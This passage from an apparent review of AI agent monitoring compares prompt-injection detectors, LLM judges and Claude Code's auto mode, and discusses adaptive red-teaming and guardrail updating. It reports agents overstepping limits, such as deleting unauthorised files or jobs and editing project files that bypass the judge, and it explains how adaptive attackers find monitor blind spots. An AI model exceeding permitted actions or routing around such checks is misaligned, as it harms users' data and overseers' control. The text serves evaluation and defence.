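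To separate the effect of new tools from everything else that changes between benchmarks, they stayed within AgentDrift and hid a growing share of tool names at test time. The traces were otherwise unchanged. The combined detector's AUROC fell steadily:

| Tool coverage | Behavioural | Combined |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 77.5% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48.3% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 22.5% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
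| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

When every tool is familiar, knowing the tools gives the combined detector a clear advantage. At 48.3% coverage the two detectors are effectively tied, and below that the tool information makes the combined detector worse. The sequence detector depends even more on tools. Its score fell from 0.936, the highest of the three, to 0.674, the lowest, and it dropped below the combined detector somewhere between 77.5% and 48.3% coverage. A team that chose the sequence detector for its high test score could have the weakest of the three after replacing most of its agent's tools.

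The reversal happens because unseen tools give the detectors inputs they never had in training. The combined detector adds up weighted evidence from tool counts and behaviour. If it recognises none of the tools, all the tool counts are zero, and their combined contribution is the same for every trace:

score = behavioural evidence + constant

A constant can't change how traces rank, so the ranking depends entirely on the behavioural weights. The detector learned those weights alongside the tool counts, which supplied the rest of the evidence. On their own, the weights work less well than those of a detector trained only on behaviour.

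The constant does affect false alarms, because it moves every trace towards or past the threshold. When the researchers removed a whole domain and its tools from training, the constant was between 1.65 and 1.90 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of an attack by between five and seven. With all tool names hidden, the combined detector's false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

The sequence detector has a similar weakness. It represents each tool by a list of learned numbers and uses one extra list for all tools it doesn't recognise. It recognises every tool in the training data, so it never learns what to do with the extra list. Its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% when all tool names were hidden.

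The repair is dropout, which hides some inputs during training. The researchers replaced a random 20% of tool names with the "unknown tool" marker, so the sequence detector had to learn to work without them. Its false positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage. Its AUROC with familiar tools was 0.943, so dropout did not reduce performance there. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with the tool counts set to zero. It then performed almost as well as the behavioural detector when the tools were new.

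Dropout makes a detector less dependent on information that may be missing, but it doesn't replace that information. With every tool hidden, the repaired sequence detector still scored below the behavioural detector (0.794 versus 0.830). It also scored lower in all five tests that held out a domain, by 0.006 to 0.061.

The detectors that read text ranked traces with new tools well. The DriftNet reimplementation, which treats a new tool name as ordinary text, scored between 0.904 and 0.959 when a domain was held out, and the word-count detector scored at least 0.980. But the held-out domain came from the same generator as the training domains, so the detectors could probably still recognise its templates. Without the AgentDojo test, these scores would look like strong evidence of generalisation.

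A fixed threshold was less reliable than the ranking, even for the reimplementation. The reimplementation's false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three held-out domains, and its recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0% in the other two. An operator would need to check the threshold on local traces even if a detector still ranked those traces well.

AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When the researchers held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behavioural one. The 50% crossing point therefore applies to these detectors on AgentDrift, and it could be different for an agent with other tools.

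### Why new tasks cost little here

Holding out tasks had almost no effect on AgentDrift. The combined detector's AUROC was 0.023 higher on unseen tasks and the sequence detector's was 0.020 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. A detector that used only tool counts scored 0.788 on unseen tasks and 0.777 on the standard split.

An earlier study, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), had found a much larger effect. It used RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks, to test a detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. One version of the detector's input used only metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response), and the other used the content of the arguments and responses.

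| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 |

Zavrak attributes the gap to detectors memorising tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector that has seen a task before can learn what its traces usually look like. For example, it might learn that a calendar task normally involves two particular tools and a short response. This helps with other traces of the same task but not with traces of new tasks.

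AgentDrift offers less to memorise. All the tasks in a domain draw on the same set of tools, so coverage stays at 100% when tasks are held out. Also, 248 of the 250 task templates appear in all four kinds of trace, so recognising a task reveals little about whether the agent was hijacked. The two findings are therefore compatible. Holding out tasks is a useful check when tasks are linked to tools or labels, but a detector that passes it may still fail when something other than the task is new.

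The size of Zavrak's gap is uncertain because the score of 0.640 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, and each test set had only about 16 tasks. Zavrak acknowledges that the content-based detector could be picking up one language model's writing style, since all the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted that model while the harmless traces came from eight. Holding out tasks would not remove this clue.

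### AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge that did transfer

AlignmentCheck, the LLM judge in Meta's LlamaFirewall, was the exception in the AgentDojo test. It was not trained on either benchmark. At each step it reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's published prompt on two language models after the agents had finished. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

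The researchers registered their predictions for AlignmentCheck before running it, including opposing predictions about whether it would transfer. This part of the study is therefore better protected against hindsight than the comparison of trained detectors.

One attractive explanation is that AlignmentCheck checks the right thing, which is whether the agent's actions match the request. In this test it did not read tool results, so it could not search for AgentDojo's five attack strings or use the length of the results instead. It was also less likely to flag unsuccessful attacks. With Llama it flagged 21.2% of them, compared with 30.8% for the word-count detector trained on AgentDojo, and with Claude it flagged 6.3%.

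But the two detectors differ in more than their training data. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and broad knowledge of what tools do, while the trained part of DriftNet has fewer than two million parameters. When the researchers hid all the tool names in AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC with Llama fell by 0.091, to 0.765, so it relies partly on what those names mean. A large model fine-tuned on AgentDrift might also transfer well, but this experiment did not include one.

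Chennabasappa and colleagues, who wrote the prompt, had already tested AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo runs, where it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9% and the share of user tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. If they refined the prompt in response to such results, 0.930 is an optimistic estimate of how it would do on an unfamiliar benchmark. AgentDojo has also been public since 2024, so it may have been in the language models' training data.

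AgentDrift is a fairer test in that respect, because it appeared more than a year after Meta published the prompt. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck scored 0.856 with Llama and 0.817 with Claude. Llama may have had an advantage, because a model from the same family wrote the traces. Both scores are well above chance but below the 0.879 scored by the combined detector, which was trained on AgentDrift.

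Some AgentDrift attacks may be hard to detect without reading the tool results. In one type, false information leads the agent to choose a legitimate action that is wrong in the circumstances. The action can look consistent with the request unless the monitor detects that the information was planted.

Ranking traces well also did not guarantee usable yes-or-no decisions. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of compromised AgentDojo traces and 17.3% of harmless ones, so most of its alerts would be false if attacks were rare. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo traces but 31.3% of the ordinary traces and hard negatives in AgentDrift. Testing the Claude version on AgentDojo alone would have underestimated its false-alarm rate on AgentDrift by a factor of about eight.

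## Outside tests of a deployed monitor: Claude Code's auto mode

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. These rates can all be correct because the testers chose different cases, defined harm differently and counted different parts of the system. Unlike the detectors in the AgentDrift tests, auto mode is a product in everyday use, so what it misses can damage real projects.

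### What auto mode checks and what it skips

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Anthropic argues that people stop paying attention to these prompts. It reported that users approved 93% of them, and later updated the figure to 97%. Auto mode gives the decision to an LLM judge. It began as a research preview on one plan, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic started making it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

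The launch post, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs. The engineering post gives a more complicated picture, in which most actions never reach the judge:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do specific actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. File writes and edits inside the project folder also run without review. This saves time, and Anthropic reasons that developers can check the edits later through version control.
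3. The judge reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic measured the judge on three sets of cases, with and without the second pass that rechecks whatever the first one flags.

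| Cases | Measure | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode would have interrupted about 40 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (0.4%). In a separate set of 52 actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, it missed about nine (17%). Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the agent had attempted these actions in real sessions.

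The second pass removed about 810 false alarms from the ordinary traffic, but it also released about five of the 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code.

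Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the first pass and to compare versions of the judge's input, so the 17% miss rate may be too low. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for that rate (nine misses in 52) is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

### A test with 128 ambiguous prompts

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 prompts requesting four kinds of work: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting code branches and restarting services. Each kind of work has 32 prompts, one for every combination of how precisely the request names its target (four levels), how many items are involved (four levels) and whether the environment is low-risk or high-risk.

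An answer key lists what the agent may and must not change in each case. In one job-cancellation task, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. No attacker is involved. The user's intention is clear, but the request is loose enough that the agent could change more than it should.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus compared each action with the answer key. The reported rates and counts give this breakdown:

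| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge blocked it | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Judge allowed it | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Never reached the judge | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful actions, an end-to-end false negative rate of 81.0%. The judge blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed, or 31.9%. Some of these blocks were repeats, because the agent often retried a blocked restart command one service at a time.

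The labels are probably good enough to support the main result. On a sample of 50 actions, a human annotator and Claude Opus agreed well (κ = 0.82). Reversing the six labels they disagreed on changes the false negative rate only to 79.6%. This doesn't correct any errors among the other 203 actions, but it would take many more to bring the rate close to 17%.

However, 78 of the 115 misses came from one kind of task, deleting stored files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions. Across the other three kinds, the figures imply that it missed 37 of 58 harmful actions, or 64%. With a different mix of tasks, the overall miss rate could have been much lower, though still well above Anthropic's figure.

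### Wrong decisions and actions nobody checked

The 115 misses have two causes. In 64 cases the judge reviewed a harmful action and mistakenly allowed it. The other 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which skip the judge by design. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it often instead edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items. The agent wasn't trying to evade the monitor, but the edit had the same effect as the command.

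Ji and colleagues report that 93 of 253 actions (36.8%) fell outside the judge's scope. Of those 93, 42 were harmless and the other 51 were misses, so this gap in scope caused 44% of the 115 total misses.

The two causes need different fixes. A perfect judge would still have missed the 51 file edits, which were never sent to it, leaving a false negative rate of 36%. Sending those edits to the existing judge would have lowered the rate only to about 70%, assuming it missed them as often as the actions it did review (64 of 91). The judge's decisions therefore caused most of the problem in this test, although the gap in coverage is easier to describe and probably easier to close.

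The judge caught broad actions more often than narrow ones. It missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the task involved a single named target and 77.6% when it involved a wide selection. Ji and colleagues suggest that the judge treats large batches as suspicious without checking whether the user authorised each item. They caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern, which was weaker within each kind of work.

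The judge also can't always tell from a command what it will do. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, and the program also overwrites a source file. In another, a database update the user requested deletes three tables. The researchers' version of auto mode allowed both commands, which were exactly what the user had asked for. Their own system blocked both by first running each command in an isolated copy and giving the approver a short report of what changed. Their version of auto mode used a different model as the judge than the deployed product does, so these cases illustrate a limit of the design but don't measure the product's performance.

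### Why 17% and 81% do not contradict each other

The biggest difference is probably the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions that had gone too far in ordinary work, and some would have been easy to recognise. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Anthropic had already found that most of the judge's misses were mistakes about consent, and the outside test covers only consent. One would therefore expect a much higher miss rate.

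The two tests also define a violation differently. In Anthropic's set, a violation was an action that someone had refused or later flagged. In the outside test, an action counted as harmful if it touched anything outside the answer key's permitted list, including items in a low-risk environment that a real user might not have cared about. Anthropic's default policy permits file operations in the working folder, so under that policy an edit to a list of stored files is not a violation.

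The user's messages also affect auto mode's decisions. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make a particular tool call was in the user's message, but blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt. The judge treats the user's messages as evidence of permission, so testers who write a harmful request as the user can turn a violation into an authorised action.

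Finally, Anthropic counts as misses only dangerous actions that the judge reviewed and allowed, while Ji and colleagues' 81.0% miss rate also includes actions the judge never received. The judge missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review. The unreviewed actions therefore explain about 11 points of the 64-point gap, and differences in the choice of cases and the definition of harm must account for most of the rest.

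Ji and colleagues say their result is not comparable with the 17%. But their abstract describes the 17% as a rate on "production traffic", which makes it sound more representative than it is, because only the 0.4% false positive rate comes from ordinary traffic.

### Which figure is closer to a user's risk

A user's risk also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful, which neither study measured. If an agent made 20 such attempts in a year, about three would get through at a 17% miss rate and about 16 at an 81% miss rate.

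For ordinary coding, 17% is probably the closer figure because the cases came from real work, but it may still be too low. The 52 cases were used for tuning, and they include only actions that somebody noticed. Overreach that people miss could be harder for a judge to recognise too. Anthropic's employees may also work differently from its customers.

The outside test is more relevant to someone whose agent manages jobs, services or stored data with similar names. Its end-to-end measure also suits users, who lose the same data whether the judge made a mistake or never reviewed the action. But the share of unreviewed actions depends heavily on how the benchmark was built. The simulated services kept their records in project files, so editing a file could have the same effect as cancelling a job. On a real computing cluster, editing a local file usually wouldn't cancel anything. Unreviewed file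 edits matter more in projects whose files control live infrastructure.

Both figures describe an early version of auto mode. By September 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* listed many more actions that the judge blocks by default, including deleting a lasting resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and making changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the named resource. Both rules address the kind of overreach that Ji and colleagues tested, so the judge may now make fewer of those errors. The page still lists local file operations in the working folder as allowed by default.

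### Comparing auto mode with human reviewers

Even a weak monitor could be an improvement if users approve nearly everything. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

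| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same. A gap this large is strong evidence that auto mode catches obviously dangerous commands more often than people who are clicking through prompts.

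The study doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. The testers worked in a temporary environment and had no project of their own to lose. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the hardest cases for auto mode are those where permission is unclear. In the earlier engineering post, Anthropic described a switch from careful manual approval to auto mode as "arguably a regression".

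Anthropic commissioned the comparison and published the results, so the test is not independent. The announcement doesn't say who wrote the commands or how many different ones there were. If the study repeated a small number, 1,053 sessions would give a precise estimate of how people respond but much less information about the range of commands auto mode can detect. The announcement also doesn't give a false positive rate for people or auto mode on the study's harmless prompts, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100% of the commands.

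A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A language model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found serious harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so a preference for manual approval on riskier projects could produce a difference even if the two modes were equally safe.

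### Two commissioned tests with attacks Anthropic had not seen

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding traces. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the judge on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

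AgentTrust's 630 scenarios lacked this kind of second test. The result suggests that the repairs covered about half of the new misses from the same source, so Anthropic had done more than patch individual cases. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes both the held-out attacks and those Apollo had shared. Anthropic does not give the rate for the held-out set alone, which would better estimate how auto mode handles attacks it was not adjusted to stop.

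In the other test, Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, though the true success rate could still be above zero.

The result is weak evidence of how well the judge works because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, equivalent to two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the newer Claude models may have become resistant to them.

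The same test was more informative about the monitor in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. That is worse for the user than Claude's result, where no attacks succeeded, but the reviewer prevented a substantial number of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer before Anthropic published the comparison.

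The result of zero on 72 scenarios comes from Anthropic's August announcement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a separate result from the Opus 5 system card, a 0% attack success rate on 129 browser scenarios, also with auto mode on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company ran most of the model's evaluations itself.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed the 72-scenario result but wanted more independent confirmation. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that an outside researcher soon afterwards described an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios and worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a best-effort convenience feature,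 and that for security users should rely on isolating the agent and restricting its network access.

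## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

None of the 720 attempts in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode succeeded, but an outside researcher soon found an attack that did. The two results are compatible because a fixed outside test set covers only a sample of attacks. Testers choose the attacks in advance and count how many the monitor catches to estimate how it would handle others from the same source. Red-teamers search for failures by revising their attacks after each result, and they can spend all their time on whatever looks weakest. They end up with a list of weaknesses, which may be rare or common in real attacks.

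### Why a fixed set can overstate protection

Suppose a test set contains 20 kinds of attack, with five examples of each, and a monitor catches all of them except the five of one kind. Its recall on the test set is 95%. An attacker who discovers which kind it misses can use that kind every time, and the monitor will then catch none of the attacks it receives.

For this to happen, four things have to be true:

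1. The monitor's misses are concentrated in certain kinds of attack.
2. The attacker can tell whether an attempt worked.
3. The attacker can afford to keep trying.
4. What the attacker learns from one attempt helps with the next.

A monitor's misses are often concentrated in certain kinds of attack. Fomin's probe, for example, caught most of the harmful requests in AdvBench but fewer than half of those in HarmBench. Test sets also leave out some kinds of attack altogether. Chu found no benchmark that covers attacks unfolding over several sessions, so benchmark scores don't measure how well a monitor handles them.

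How much an attacker can observe depends on the deployment. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and see what score it gives a text, so an attacker can do all the testing in private. Someone who hides instructions on a web page for a company's internal agent may get no feedback unless the attack works. Retrying is usually easy, since a new attempt only requires new text, but it becomes riskier if somebody investigates the blocked attempts.

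There is good evidence that attackers can reuse what they learn. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 language models. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the models.

When all four conditions hold, the gap between results on fixed and adaptive tests can be very large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were detectors, including PIGuard. Attackers who could revise their attempts eventually succeeded against PIGuard in 71% of cases, although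 it later did well on BELLS-O's fixed set.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. The researchers were proposing their own defence and ran the comparison on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so 50% is probably too high for a typical case.

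### The agent-hijacking study of January 2025

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured this gap on a single agent in an early experiment. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent using Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack on that benchmark succeeded against it 11% of the time.

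CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular agent, using a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks. The agent had not changed, so the increase came from the attacks. Testing on separate tasks makes it unlikely that the team had simply tuned the attacks to the test cases. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

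In a second experiment, CAISI gave the agent five kinds of malicious task, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time.

The study tested an agent, so neither increase measures how often a monitor misses attacks. The model is also two years old. But the same design would work well for a monitor. Testers would keep the monitor frozen and compare its results on existing attacks with its results on attacks made specifically to beat it.

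CAISI has since continued this work on agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, in which participants found at least one successful attack against every model. In October 2026 the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published guidance with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. (A recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

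NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including validating and securing monitors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to red-team their monitors with people and AI systems, and to have independent outsiders assess their monitoring.

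### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each independent try (p = 5%), the chance that it works at least once in ten tries (k = 10) is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

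The independence assumption often fails, as CAISI's results show. With p = 57% and k = 25, the formula gives a chance of success of almost exactly 100%, but CAISI observed 80%. The likely reason is that p varied between cases, and applying the formula to an average p hides the cases where retrying is useless. For example, if attacks never succeeded in 20% of the cases and succeeded 71% of the time in the other 80%, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25.

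The competition results show the same problem. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios in the results, each scenario would have had about 324, and the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in only 13. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

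A rule-based monitor normally gives the same verdict on the same input, so repeating an identical attack against it is especially unhelpful, and an attacker has to change something between attempts.

The formula can also give too low an answer, because attackers learn. Suppose the chance of success is 5% for each of the first five attempts and 20% for each of the next five. The chance of at least one success is then about 75%, compared with 40% if the chance stayed at 5% for all ten.

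An operator can limit k by responding to alerts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the operator cuts off the attacker after three failures, the chance of a success falls from 40% to about 14%, even though the monitor is no better at recognising attacks. This works less well if the attacker can open new accounts or plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

### When nobody is searching for a weakness

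Many deployments don't face an attacker who can observe and retry. If an agent reads only files written by a company's own staff, outsiders have no way to insert an attack. Some attackers will copy a published attack and move on when it fails, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attempts. In these cases, a fixed set of attacks similar to the expected ones is a better guide than a red team's success rate, which would probably be too pessimistic. The operator needs to recheck the assumption that attackers won't adapt whenever someone connects the agent to email or the web.

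Accidental harm needs a different test, because nobody is choosing actions to get past the monitor. CAISI's January 2026 request for information separated the risk of hostile data from the risk that a model causes harm without any hostile input. The October guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

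To measure accidental harm, testers need a representative sample of ordinary work, including ambiguous requests. They can then count how often the agent goes too far and how often the monitor stops it. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are closer to such a sample than any collection of prompt injections is.

An agent can adapt to a monitor without hostile intent, as Claude Code does when it looks for another way to finish a task after auto mode blocks an action. Recorded actions can't show what the agent would have done after a block. To test for harm from this behavior, testers should run the agent with the monitor on and let the agent continue after each block.

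### What a red-team result shows

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness, but the same attack may fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many failed, but at least half worked again even on the Claude and GPT families, which were among the most resistant.

A success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how hard the attackers tried, what they could see and when they stopped. The competition's rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these are averages over people whose skill varied widely. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of attacks that worked across models and scenarios, and in four of those groups one participant supplied all the attacks.

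The attackers also had unusually good access, since they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks that get only one turn. This is reasonable with respect to access, but an expert with the same access could succeed much more often than the average participant. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names and most faced 130 to 160 attackers.

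An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on when testers stop. Suppose a team finds a working attack on its 20th attempt. If it stops there, it reports a success rate of 5%. If it then repeats the attack successfully 80 times, it reports 81%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives both kinds of rate for an earlier competition. About 3% of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded, but a benchmark built from the competition data had a success rate near 100%.

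If red-teamers find no successful attack, they have shown only that their own effort wasn't enough to find one. On one set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded in every case. A team using only the automated search would have reported no weakness in nearly a third of the cases.

Reports should therefore state how much effort went into the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does this for two tests of companies' internal monitors. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, that would have shown that one or two specialists could not find a weakness in three weeks. This is useful to know, but it is much weaker than a claim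 that the monitors are secure. The methods for such tests are still new, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes its campaign as a pilot for developing them.

### Retiring and replacing used attacks

Once developers fix a weakness, rerunning the attack that exposed it shows only whether the fix works, as with Yang's patched scenarios. The attack is still useful as a training example or regression test, but measuring protection against new attacks requires new ones.

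Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a production system that works this way. It updates a guardrail from the Chinese technology company Sangfor, which screens text going into and out of customers' language models. The guardrail is not an agent monitor and handles only single requests or exchanges, but an agent monitor could use the same procedure:

1. Security staff confirm that the guardrail has missed a new threat and collect at least 30 examples.
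2. Language models use these examples to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts.
3. The system retrains the guardrail on a selection of the new texts together with the data from earlier rounds.
4. It tests the new version on separate examples of the new threat and on the earlier threats.

A new version can be released only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on F1 for the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. The earlier threats have become regression tests. The paper follows six rounds, three prompted by new jailbreak methods and three by new kinds of harmful content. All figures are F1 scores:

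| New threat | Original guardrail | Just before its update | Just after its update | After all six rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Jailbreak method | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2. Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3. Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4. Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5. Jailbreak method | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
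| 6. Jailbreak method | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The last column shows that later updates did not undo the earlier fixes. The first two columns of scores show that earlier updates added between 3 and 11 points on threats the company had not yet addressed. The update aimed at each threat added between 11 and 74. By the sixth round the guardrail scored at least 93 on each of the five threats it had already trained on but only 68.7 on the next one, so its scores on attacks already used in training would have been a poor guide to how it would handle the new threat.

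The scores before each update probably understate the guardrail's usual performance, because the company chose threats the guardrail had missed. The scores after each update probably overstate how well it would handle new attacks. The company built the test sets itself, mostly from its own traffic, and in two rounds it trained the guardrail further because the first version scored below 95. As a partial check, the researchers reproduced one published attack for each of the three jailbreak methods, and the final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1. They did not report letting anyone search for new weaknesses in the updated guardrail.

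Testers also need to replace the harmless examples. On the fifth threat, the original guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful texts but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught almost the same share of harmful texts but flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones. A test that reran only the attacks would have missed nearly all of this improvement, and it would also fail to show when a fix blocks every text that resembles an attack.

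Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026, usually within a day, and passed the 15th to its staff after two failed attempts. At that speed, a test set can go out of date within weeks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios. They give each participating company the attacks on its own models, and the company can train on them, so the next competition needs different attacks.

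Outsiders testing a monitor could divide the attacks they find into two parts, give one to the developer and use the other to test the repaired version, as Apollo did with auto mode. Close variants of an attack should stay in the same part to prevent leakage. After the retest, the outsiders can give the developer the remaining attacks for training and regression tests, then start a new search.

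## How a monitor's results should be scored and reported

A monitor's accuracy can change even when the monitor does not, because it depends on how many of the test cases are harmful. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. With those two rates fixed, accuracy and precision depend only on prevalence:

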